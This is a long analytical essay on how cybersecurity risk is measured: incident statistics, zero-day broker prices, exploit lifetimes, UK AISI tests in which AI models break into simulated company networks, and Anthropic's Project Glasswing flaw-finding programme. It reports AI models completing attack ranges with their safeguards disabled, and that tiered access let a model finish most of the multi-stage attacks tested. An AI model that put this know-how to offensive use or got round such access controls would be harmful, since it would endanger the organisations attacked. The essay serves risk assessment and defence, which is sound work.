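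The result also depends on the denominator. Internet traffic has grown faster than the number of users, partly because people watch more video, which gives thieves little more to steal. Dividing cybercrime by traffic therefore makes the trend look better than dividing it by users. Cyentia divides by the number of firms and finds that the risk rose by a factor of 3.7. But a typical firm had far more of its business online in 2024 than in 2008. If it had four times as many connected systems, the risk per system would have fallen slightly.

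The median loss rose about eightfold, from 0.08 to 0.65 per cent of the victim's yearly revenue. Multiplying this by the 3.7-fold rise in the chance of an incident suggests that the burden on a typical firm grew about thirtyfold. But the median is a poor guide to the worst cases, which dominate the average. The 95th-percentile loss, measured relative to yearly revenue, was above 100 per cent in both 2008 and 2024 and grew by only 15 per cent. The expected loss therefore probably grew much less than thirtyfold.

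Healey and Jain want total incidents to fall even as people connect more devices, a goal they compare to economies growing while their carbon emissions fall. This is a harder test than Jardine's, and the records since 2008 don't show total incidents falling.

### Who collects the figures

Nearly every organization that collects these figures has something to sell, and a rising threat helps sell it. That doesn't make the figures false. Mandiant, for example, reported for years that dwell times, the periods intruders go undetected, were falling. But these companies see only their own customers, who change from year to year.

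| Collector | What it sells | What else can move its figures |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Investigations and other security services | The mix of criminals and spies among its cases |
| Verizon | Network and security services | Which organisations contribute data |
| Qualys | Tools for finding and fixing flaws | The number of machines it scans, and additions to CISA's catalogue |
| Veracode and Cobalt | Code scans and test break-ins | Which companies pay for tests |
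| Cyentia Institute | Research and analysis; CISA sponsored the 2025 study | Disclosure laws, lawsuits and late reports |
| IBM | Security software and consulting | How thoroughly victims investigate |
| Resilience | Cyber insurance | Which companies it agrees to insure |
| FBI | Nothing | Victims' willingness to complain |

A change in who contributes data could greatly affect Verizon's figures. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that confirmed breaches rose from 12,195 in one edition to over 22,000 in the next. No other measure of breaches here came close to doubling in a year, so some of the change in how attackers got in may reflect new contributors.

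Late reporting can make security appear to improve when it hasn't. Cyentia's incident count drops at the end of 2024 only because many incidents take months to become public. When Cyentia used a faster source based on news reports for that quarter, it found more than 3,500 incidents and no drop.

New European rules will soon distort these series again. The Cyber Resilience Act now obliges manufacturers to report exploited flaws, so European authorities will probably hear of more of them, and sooner. Time to exploit may then appear to shorten even if attackers are no faster. In the United States, by contrast, CISA has a third fewer staff and may add fewer flaws to its catalogue. Organisations would then have fewer to fix, and their patching record would look better than it is.

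## What it costs to break in: exploit prices and test attacks

Incident counts go up when there are more attackers, even if every target is as well defended as before. The cost of breaking into a particular system doesn't have this problem. Researchers can estimate it from the prices buyers offer for exploits, or from test attacks on networks built for the purpose.

### The cost to break a system

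Cryptographers have long rated a code by the cost of the cheapest known attack on it. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, applied the same idea to software, defining a product's "cost to break" as the least anyone could expect to spend finding and exploiting a vulnerability in it. If breaking in costs $1,000, a thief has no reason to do it to steal $100, unless he can use the same attack on ten or more victims.

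*Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes a product's strength from the risk of using it. Strength is the expected cost of finding a vulnerability in the product, while risk also depends on how many adversaries there are. The cost doesn't depend on the number of adversaries, or on whether victims notice and report break-ins. But it falls when attackers get better tools, even if the product stays the same, so it isn't quite a measure of absolute security.

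Schechter proposed using rewards to measure the cost of breaking into a program. Suppose a company pays $20,000 for a working exploit against a hospital records program. A criminal could have bought the same exploit for that price, so breaking in costs at most $20,000 until someone fixes the flaw. To find a lower limit, the program's maker offers $20,000 for every new flaw and fixes each one reported. Once nobody can supply another flaw at that price, breaking in probably costs more.

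The lower limit is the less reliable of the two. Reports may also stop because skilled people haven't heard of the offer, or because somebody else pays more. In 2025, Apple offered $2 million for an exploit that takes over an iPhone without any action by the user (Schneier 2025, *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*). The year before, a commercial buyer had offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits. If nobody claims Apple's reward, the finders may have sold their exploits elsewhere.

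### Published prices for exploits

According to 9to5Mac, brokers such as Zerodium and Crowdfense buy zero-day exploits and say they resell them to other organisations, usually government agencies or their contractors. Both have published the prices they offer. The table uses Zerodium's prices as quoted in Schneier's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*. Crowdfense's prices come from Security Affairs for 2019 and SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* for 2024. The categories match only roughly, and the prices are not adjusted for inflation.

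| Target | Zerodium before January 2019 | Zerodium from January 2019 | Crowdfense 2019 | Crowdfense 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, no action by the user | $1.5m | $2m | $3m | $5m–7m (any iPhone zero-day) |
| iPhone, one click by the user | $1m | $1.5m | No figure | No separate figure |
| Android phone | No figure | No figure | $3m | Up to $5m |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | $0.5m | $1m | No figure | $3m–5m |
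| Safari browser | No figure | No figure | No figure | Up to $3.5m |
| Chrome browser | No figure | No figure | No figure | Up to $3m |

Crowdfense's offer for an iPhone exploit rose by between 67 and 133 per cent in five years, a pace at which it would double every four to seven years. The highest offer came from the Russian broker Operation Zero, which in 2023 advertised up to $20 million for a full set of exploits against iPhones or Android phones, according to SecurityWeek.

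These prices are offers, and the brokers don't say how many exploits they bought or what they paid. Crowdfense considers only fully functional exploits, and the top prices are for complete sets that nobody else has. It prices partial sets case by case, and its payouts start at $10,000. Its 2024 budget of $30 million would buy only four to six iPhone exploits at the listed prices. A high offer also advertises a broker at little cost if few people can meet the conditions.

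Criminals who attack ordinary businesses pay far less. In Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, the typical buyer on underground forums offered $2,000 for an exploit of a known vulnerability, while buyers of zero-days were willing to pay over $10,000. Sellers still found customers months or even years after the vendor released a fix. Breaking into a hospital that is slow to install fixes therefore costs much closer to $2,000 than to $7 million, and may cost even less if a criminal can trick an employee into giving him a password.

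### Why prices rise

An exploit's price can rise because the target has become harder to break into or because more people want to break into it. Suppose six researchers could each build one iPhone exploit, at costs of $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $6 million. Each buyer wants their own exploit, and all pay the same price.

| Situation | Exploits sold | Price | Cheapest researcher's cost |
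|---|---|---|---|
| Three buyers | 3 | $3m | $1m |
| Six buyers, same phone | 6 | $6m | $1m |
| Three buyers, phone twice as hard to break | 3 | $6m | $2m |

The price doubles in both of the last two rows, but the phone is more secure only in the last. The number of exploits sold would distinguish the two cases, but the brokers don't publish it. The price is also well above the cheapest researcher's cost, and that cost is what Schechter wanted to measure.

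Specialists disagree about which explanation matters more. In Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves*, Brian Gorenc, who ran a programme that buys vulnerabilities so vendors can fix them, pointed to governments and other rich buyers. Dmitri Alperovitch thought iPhone exploits were expensive because they were scarce. Both causes probably contributed to the $20 million offer, since 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price* mentions better phone security and Russia's war in Ukraine.

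A specialist told CyberScoop in 2017 that turning a flaw into a working exploit was much harder than it had been two or three years earlier. This supports the view that security improved in the products brokers care about most, but doesn't show by how much. It is weak evidence about hospital equipment, which rarely appears on brokers' lists.

### How long an exploit lasts

The cost of an attack also depends on how long the exploit works. If a $1 million exploit lasts ten years, it costs its owner $100,000 a year. If the vendor fixes the flaw after one year, the owner has to spend the money again.

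The best-known study of exploit lifetimes is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart for the Rand Corporation. They obtained data on more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, 40 per cent of which were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). Developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days after someone found the flaw. Zero-days lasted an average of 6.9 years from private discovery to public disclosure.

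The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter of the exploits lasted at least a decade and another quarter less than 18 months. Ablon and Bogart found nothing that predicted which would last. Neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely available programs disappeared sooner than others. If the exploits' lifetimes followed an exponential curve with an average of 6.9 years, 23 per cent would last more than ten years and 20 per cent less than 18 months. These shares are close to the reported ones, so the exploits seem to have aged much like the flaws in open-source projects, where old flaws were no more likely to be found than new ones.

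Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders would independently find about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. If that rate held, by 2030 outsiders would have found only about 21 per cent of the flaws an intelligence agency held in 2026. The estimate became part of the debate over whether governments should tell vendors about flaws or keep them secret, because secrecy does less harm if nobody else is likely to find the flaw.

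Both figures met with objections. A British disarmament think tank's review, BASIC's *Zero Days, Millions in damage*, criticised the data set and the assumptions. Brown, whose company Exodus sells exploits, told Motherboard (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*) that in his experience exploits lasted about one year on average and three at most. He also said that fixes and disclosures had become much more common in the previous five years. If he is right, an average over 2002 to 2016 would overstate how long exploits lasted near the end of that period.

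A later RAND study compared types of software using publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. On average, vulnerabilities lasted longest in IT infrastructure software, at 1,115 days for the kind built for large organisations and 1,078 days for other kinds. RAND suggested that exploits for this software therefore cost less to develop. A public catalogue leaves out flaws that are still secret, so these averages of about three years don't show that lifetimes have halved since 2017.

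The 5.7 per cent rate is now too old for forecasting. Like the number of vulnerability reports, it depends on how many people search for flaws, and AI systems have since added a great deal of searching. An assessor who expects a secret flaw to stay secret until 2030 needs newer evidence.

### Test attacks by AI models

Tests on a simulated network, called a cyber range, show directly whether an attacker succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a range called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

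In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

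These success rates affect the attacker's cost:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

Raising the success rate from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10 halves the cost of a success if the cost per attempt stays the same. But with only ten attempts each, two equally capable versions that succeed a little under half the time would differ by at least that much in about 26 per cent of comparisons. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of progress.

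The Last Ones is an easy target. The attacker starts with access to the network, which has no defensive tools and nobody watching it. The test also doesn't penalize a model for actions that would alert a real security team. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Because the range stays the same, better results on it measure attackers' progress, not whether real networks have improved. To measure defenders' progress, researchers would have to test the same attacker against typical networks from different years. A saved copy of an AI model suits this test better than a person because it doesn't learn from each job. If a 2026 model broke into fewer typical hospital networks in 2030, that would be evidence of better absolute security. Some of its failures might only be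 due to unfamiliarity with newer software, so researchers would have to let it read the manuals.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI also gives models separate cyber tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, that it completes four times out of five. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

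In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they had started a new one. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' association, said the same generation of models was still on trend. AISI's tasks can't show whether the trend has changed. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take 8 hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of those six. For most tasks, AISI also used experts' estimates of how long a person would take instead of timing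 anyone.

A longer horizon lets attackers hand over longer pieces of work without a specialist, which matters most to criminals who could not previously afford one. It doesn't reduce the cost of every attack by the same factor.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It imitates a research company with stronger protections, and unlike in The Last Ones, the designers planted no route for the attacker to find. The designers expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

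On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a success at $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours. At $100 an hour, $168 would pay a human specialist for less than two hours of work.

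Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The range had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff and no AI system responding to the intrusion.
- A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details.
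- One of the protections built into Windows was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked fixes released since September 2026.

The lack of security staff may be the most important omission. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, against 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51 per cent. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Zero Energy barely tested the ability to evade detection, which improved least.

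The models might do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance, and AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Real companies also have old equipment and careless users, which the test range did not. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

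The $168 covers only the use of the model. A criminal would also need a model without safeguards, a way into the network and some means of avoiding detection. Haigh expects models without safeguards to become easier to get in 2027, when models as capable as Astra will probably be available with open weights, so anyone can download them and run them without the developer's controls. He bases this on AISI's estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by four to six months. But when AISI compared open and closed models earlier in 2026, it warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in capability.

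### Whether prices and tests agree

Exploit prices suggest that breaking into some products became more expensive up to 2024, while the tests suggest that attacking a company network became much cheaper in 2026. Both can be true because they cover different years and different kinds of work. An iPhone exploit has to defeat one product that a rich company has spent years hardening. An attack on a company network may not need an exploit that good. It requires the skill to find ordinary weaknesses across many machines and combine them, and AI now supplies that skill cheaply.

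AI may also make phone exploits cheaper. *Failure got cheap*, a personal blog post by lucavauda, describes an AI search that found a flaw people had missed for 27 years. The search took 1,000 attempts and cost less than $20,000 in all. One flaw is not a complete phone exploit, so this doesn't show that a $7 million offer is out of date. If AI lowers the cost of building these exploits, brokers' offers should eventually fall, unless the number of buyers grows just as fast.

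The assessor might reasonably assume that breaking into a hospital director's iPhone will still be expensive for a spy in 2030. She should not assume the same for a ransomware gang attacking the hospital's network. The cheapest available attack determines the gang's cost, and better phones and browsers don't make it more expensive to exploit an old, unpatched server.

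## Whether AI favours defence in the long run

The AI models of 2026 made some attacks much cheaper, but defenders can use the same models. A gang can use them to search a hospital's records software for a way in, and the software's maker can use them to find flaws to fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for finding vulnerabilities may also help attackers, and lists the balance between the two sides among its open questions. Whether the hospital is safer in 2030 depends partly on which side gains more from the extra searching.

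### The argument from scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that when both sides invest more, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. They compare defence to a border wall. Extending the wall from half the border to all of it doubles the cost but far more than doubles the protection, because invaders can no longer go round it.

In software, the gaps in the wall are flaws that an attacker knows about and defenders don't. While both sides have found only a few of a program's flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Once defenders have found nearly all the flaws, they already know about most of what the attacker finds, and his supply runs out. In symbols:

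zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

N is the number of flaws in the program, A the number the attacker finds, and D the number defenders find. The fraction is the share of flaws that defenders missed. The formula assumes that the two sides search independently, that developers add no new flaws in the meantime, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that allowing for overlapping searches or diminishing returns does not change the basic pattern.

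Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. The attacker then knows of 100p(1−p) flaws, on average, that the defender has missed. That is 9 if each side finds 10 per cent, 25 if each finds 50 per cent, and about 1 if each finds 99 per cent. The attacker's advantage grows until each side finds half the flaws, then shrinks.

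The early part of the curve supports Eric Rescorla's doubts about the value of finding and fixing flaws. If defenders have found few flaws, they have probably missed the ones an attacker knows about. But his argument no longer holds when defenders find most of them. An attacker who wants one zero-day has to find two flaws if defenders know half of them, ten if they know 90 per cent, and all 100 if they know 99 per cent.

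Counting flaws makes the defenders' position look better than it is, because an attacker may need only one to break in. Even when attacker and defender each find 99 per cent of a program's flaws, there is a 63 per cent chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day in it.

A zero-day in one program does not necessarily give an attacker the whole network. Suppose a hospital has three layers of protection, and each stops nine attempts in ten. One attempt in 1,000 gets through. A fourth layer of the same quality reduces that to one in 10,000, which makes up for a tenfold increase in attempts. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, but an attacker with an administrator's password may get past several at once.

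The formula also covers only flaws in software. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks that trick people for future work, and it is doubtful that such attacks follow the same curve, because an employee who spots one fraudulent phone call may still fall for the next, whereas a fixed flaw stays fixed. Some kinds of defence may also never reach the stage where more investment favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably never does, because interceptors get in each other's way before they can cover every path to the target.

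### How patching and new code change the result

In the simple version, a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it. In practice, someone has to write a fix, and then each owner has to install it. If fixes reach only 70 per cent of targets, the attacker can use 100p(1−0.7p) flaws on an average target, or about 30 when both sides find 99 per cent. Nearly all of these are known vulnerabilities that the target's owner has not fixed.

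New code adds flaws. Suppose an update contains 20 new flaws, and defenders have not searched it yet, while attackers search it as thoroughly as they search the old code. The table shows how many flaws an attacker can use on an average target, rounded to whole numbers.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Fixes reach every target | Fixes reach 70% of targets | Every target, plus 20 unsearched new flaws | 70% of targets, plus 20 unsearched new flaws |
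|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 50% | 25 | 33 | 35 | 43 |
| 90% | 9 | 33 | 27 | 51 |
| 99% | 1 | 30 | 21 | 50 |

The long-run gain for defenders nearly disappears in the last column. It disappears entirely if fixes reach fewer than half of targets, because every improvement in searching then gives attackers more flaws they can use. When most flaws are already found, installing fixes matters much more than finding the rest. If fixes reach 70 per cent of targets, raising the share of flaws that both sides find from 90 to 99 per cent leaves an average target with about three fewer usable flaws, while extending fixes to 95 per cent of targets leaves it with about 24 fewer.

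Even these figures may be too favourable, because a fix helps attackers find the flaw it repairs. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) explains that comparing the old and new versions of a program narrows the search to a handful of lines. When each side finds half the flaws and fixes reach 70 per cent of targets, attackers who could reconstruct every fixed flaw this way would have 40 usable flaws instead of 33.

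Two things could improve the result for defenders. First, developers can search new code before they release it, when most attackers can't see it. If they do this thoroughly, the 20 extra flaws never reach users. Second, both sides may find the same flaws, because AI tools could be more alike than human searchers are. If the attacker and the defenders run the same model and find the same 50 flaws, the attacker is left with no zero-days rather than 25.

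Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. They think it would favour defence in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than developers add new ones. The table adds the condition that owners install the fixes.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic wrote that progress, once limited by how fast people could find flaws, was now limited by how fast they could verify, report and fix them. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic extended the project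 to about 150 more organisations in June.

The most widely quoted total, at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, comes from a survey of some of the partners. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that more than 33,000 of these were high or critical severity, and that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many they had fixed. So we can't tell from the total how much safer the software became.

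Anthropic has also run its own searches of open-source software, and publishes figures on what it found. The table includes its May figures, as reported in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

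| Date | What the count covers | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 97 |
| May 2026 | High or critical flaws reported to open-source projects | 530 | 75 |
| 2 November 2026 | All findings, including many that nobody has verified | 37,966 | 217 |
| 2 November 2026 | Findings in the public ledger, without duplicates and withdrawals | 5,276 | 217 |

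VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, calls the November result a "staggering failure". Maintainers, the people who look after these projects, had fixed only 0.6 per cent of all findings, but they can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. They had received reports of about 5,080 of the flaws in the ledger, including those already fixed, and had fixed about 4 per cent of these.

Even that is probably too low. VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs (standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. It also notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in large batches. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The public record therefore covers the open-source part of the project, where fixing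 is likely to be slowest because volunteers maintain much of the software.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. He also disputed that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. His first objection still applies to the partners' results, which outsiders can't check. It matters less to whether AI favours defence in the long run, because defenders gain from the search for flaws whichever company's model does it.

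Much of the delay comes from checking reports. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. It started a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive all of theirs at once. Both steps shift the checking to maintainers, who may already have too much work. Some had asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly.

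The quality of the reports also varies. Anthropic says 94.2 per cent of its findings are genuine flaws. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, went through 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic and decided that 19 of them were not vulnerabilities. He confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine of the 34. Results from one project don't disprove an average over thousands of findings, but they show how much work false reports can create for a single maintainer.

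### Firefox and Linux

Mozilla had a much better experience with its Firefox browser. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. From 2011 to 2020, people found about 180 Firefox vulnerabilities a year. If the counts are comparable, that release fixed about as many as people used to find in eighteen months.

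Firefox meets nearly all the conditions that defenders need for the scaling argument to hold. Mozilla owns the code, pays staff who can fix it, and sends updates straight to users. But the 271 fixes don't show how many flaws remain. If Mozilla repeated the search with the same model and budget and found far fewer flaws, that would be good evidence that it was running out of flaws to find.

Microsoft tested an AI tool on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and it took about 22 minutes and $3.60 on average to verify each suspected flaw, according to an editorial in the Times Leader, an American newspaper. At that price, checking all 29,000 of Anthropic's candidates would cost about $104,000. Other programs may be harder to check, and someone still has to write and test each fix. But if a machine can verify reports this cheaply, a shortage of people to do it may not last long.

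No published data show how many of Glasswing's fixes have reached users. On Anthropic's dashboard, "patched upstream" means only that a fix has entered the project's own code. A hospital may then have to wait for its supplier to include the fix in a product, and for its own staff to install it. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, puts the average time to deploy a fix at 55 days.

### Where software was on the curve in 2026

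In the simple version of the model, the overlap between two independent searches gives a rough estimate of the share of flaws that people have found. If defenders have found half of a program's flaws, they should know of about half of the flaws an attacker finds.

Unit 42 built an AI system called NOVA that searched 3,915 open-source projects for two months and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. Help Net Security reports that 85 of them, or 0.6 per cent, matched anything in the public record. If NOVA's findings were a random sample of the flaws in these projects, other searchers had found and published less than 1 per cent of those flaws. Most of the 85 became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them, so other people were finding some of the same flaws at about the same time.

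This estimate is probably too low. The public record leaves out flaws that people have found but not yet published. NOVA also looks for different flaws from older tools. Only 8 per cent of its findings are of kinds that fuzzers usually catch, and many of the rest are errors in deciding what each user may do. Unit 42 has not named the affected projects, so outsiders cannot confirm that the flaws are real.

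Anthropic's ledger suggests a higher figure. About 23 per cent of its public entries are marked as duplicates, and VulnCheck thinks other people often find and fix these flaws while the reports are pending. But the number of duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, which looks more like a change in record-keeping than a surge in discoveries by others. Some entries may also repeat Anthropic's own findings.

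Both shares are well below the 50 per cent at which the simple curve turns. If they are even roughly right, most open-source software was still at the stage where more searching by both sides helps attackers. A few heavily searched programs, such as Firefox, may be further along the curve. The assessor should therefore not assume that every program a hospital uses is at the same point on it.

### Exploitation and AI-assisted attacks

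If AI had already helped attackers find many useful flaws, they should be exploiting some of the ones that defenders later found. So far they have exploited few. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities whose discovery it traced to Anthropic. Todd cites a wider VulnCheck count for the first half of 2026, in which attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the usual rate for all vulnerabilities.

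The Times Leader editorial cites a lower figure from Google. Disclosures roughly doubled over the first half of the year, and attackers had exploited only about 0.2 per cent of the vulnerabilities found. But this share can fall without anybody becoming safer. If attackers exploit 20 of the 5,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in one month and 20 of the 10,000 disclosed in a later month, the share halves even though they exploited the same number.

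Attackers also don't need most of the flaws that exist. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, told Todd that attackers choose flaws that they can reach and that lead to something worth stealing. Recently disclosed flaws have had little time to appear in attacks, and investigators miss some attacks.

By the autumn of 2026 criminals were using AI to find vulnerabilities and coordinate attacks. The editorial found little evidence of widespread success and concluded that defenders had at least a temporary advantage. That lack of evidence is weak support for the conclusion, because intruders seldom leave proof of which tools they used. Criminals could also use AI to exploit old, unpatched flaws, and these attacks would not appear in any count of AI-discovered vulnerabilities. Exploitation became faster and patching slower in 2025, which suggests that attacks on old flaws are the more immediate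 danger for a hospital.

### Near-term danger and long-term gain

The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and think it could favour defenders later. Their 2026 consultation attributes this mainly to differences in the two sides' work. AI can shorten an attacker's job by combining several steps, such as finding a flaw, writing an exploit and composing a convincing message. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change systems that people are using. AI can't shorten these jobs as easily, because they involve many people and machines. Schneier has also predicted near-term danger and a possible long-term gain.

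Project Glasswing fits the near-term part of this view, because searching for vulnerabilities sped up enormously within a few months and fixing them did not keep pace. The Times Leader editorial disagrees, but it judges by the damage attackers have done so far, while the consultation considers which tasks AI speeds up. Both could be right for a while if defenders get the best models first.

Defenders do get the most capable models first at present. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access for security professionals. Todd reports that in tests of multi-stage attacks, the generally available model's safeguards blocked the first request every time. For professionals with the middle level of access, the safeguards blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 of 50 attacks. But the National Academies think such restrictions are unlikely to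 last, because capable models spread in many ways, including through the release of open weights. If open models lag the best closed ones by only four to six months, as AISI estimates, the head start helps defenders only if they fix flaws much faster than the open-source projects in Anthropic's ledger have.

The consultation describes a longer-term defence in which AI systems would continuously watch an organisation's network, look for and repair flaws, and respond to intruders, all using the same up-to-date picture of the network. Attackers can't easily get that picture, so defenders would have an advantage even without a better model. This is the strongest reason to expect a long-term gain, but it applies only to organisations that know what systems they own. According to the National Academies, the gain also depends on investment, better measurement and incentives that reward security.

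### Coverage and institutions

In Healey's approach, any lasting gain depends on how many organisations a defence reaches. Attackers benefit from scale because a single exploit can work against many victims. Healey therefore wants policymakers to seek the same advantage by favouring measures that protect many organisations at once, at the least cost. For example, an automatic update that reaches every hospital would be preferable to a tool that each hospital has to buy, configure and staff.

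The model's results support his view, since coverage makes the biggest difference once searching is good. Anthropic's new programme helps somewhat with coverage, because regional hospitals and municipal utilities can apply for its broadest level of access. But a hospital with a better tool for finding flaws still needs someone to act on the findings, and it often can't change its suppliers' software.

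### Organisations that were not worth attacking

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives a much less hopeful account, focused on trailing organisations. It points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. If an attacker invests something and the defender invests nothing, the attacker has the advantage, regardless of which side would have it if both spent heavily.

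Murphy and Stone argue that many weak organisations have been safe mainly because attacking them was not worth the trouble. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this "attacker scarcity". Sophisticated attacks used to take rare expertise and a lot of time, so only a limited number of targets faced serious pressure at once. That limit no longer holds if AI supplies the expertise.

An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. An attack on a small clinic costs a gang $1,000 in a specialist's time and has a 10 per cent chance of bringing in a $5,000 ransom. The average return is $500, which is less than the cost, so the gang leaves the clinic alone. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the same attack makes an average profit of $400, even though the clinic's defences have not changed. To make the attack unprofitable again, the clinic would have to cut the chance of success from 10 per cent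 to below 2 per cent.

The argument probably applies less to hospitals than to clinics, because ransomware gangs already attack hospitals. Gangs would also still have to pay people to negotiate ransoms and launder the money, even if break-ins became cheaper. But even if leading organisations gain from AI, the argument is a good reason to expect more attacks on trailing ones.

### Reasons to doubt any general answer

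Other researchers doubt that the question has one answer. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, holds that the net advantage is "not predetermined", varies from one AI tool to another, and depends on how people choose to develop and use these tools. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way.

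That is reasonable advice for someone choosing policies. An assessor estimating losses in 2030 can't avoid the question so easily, because her result depends on how often attacks succeed. She can, however, make separate estimates for different targets instead of relying on one general answer. The case for a long-term gain in security is fairly good for a browser that updates itself, but AI-assisted searches for flaws could easily make a scanner less secure if its maker rarely issues fixes.

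### Observations that would support each position

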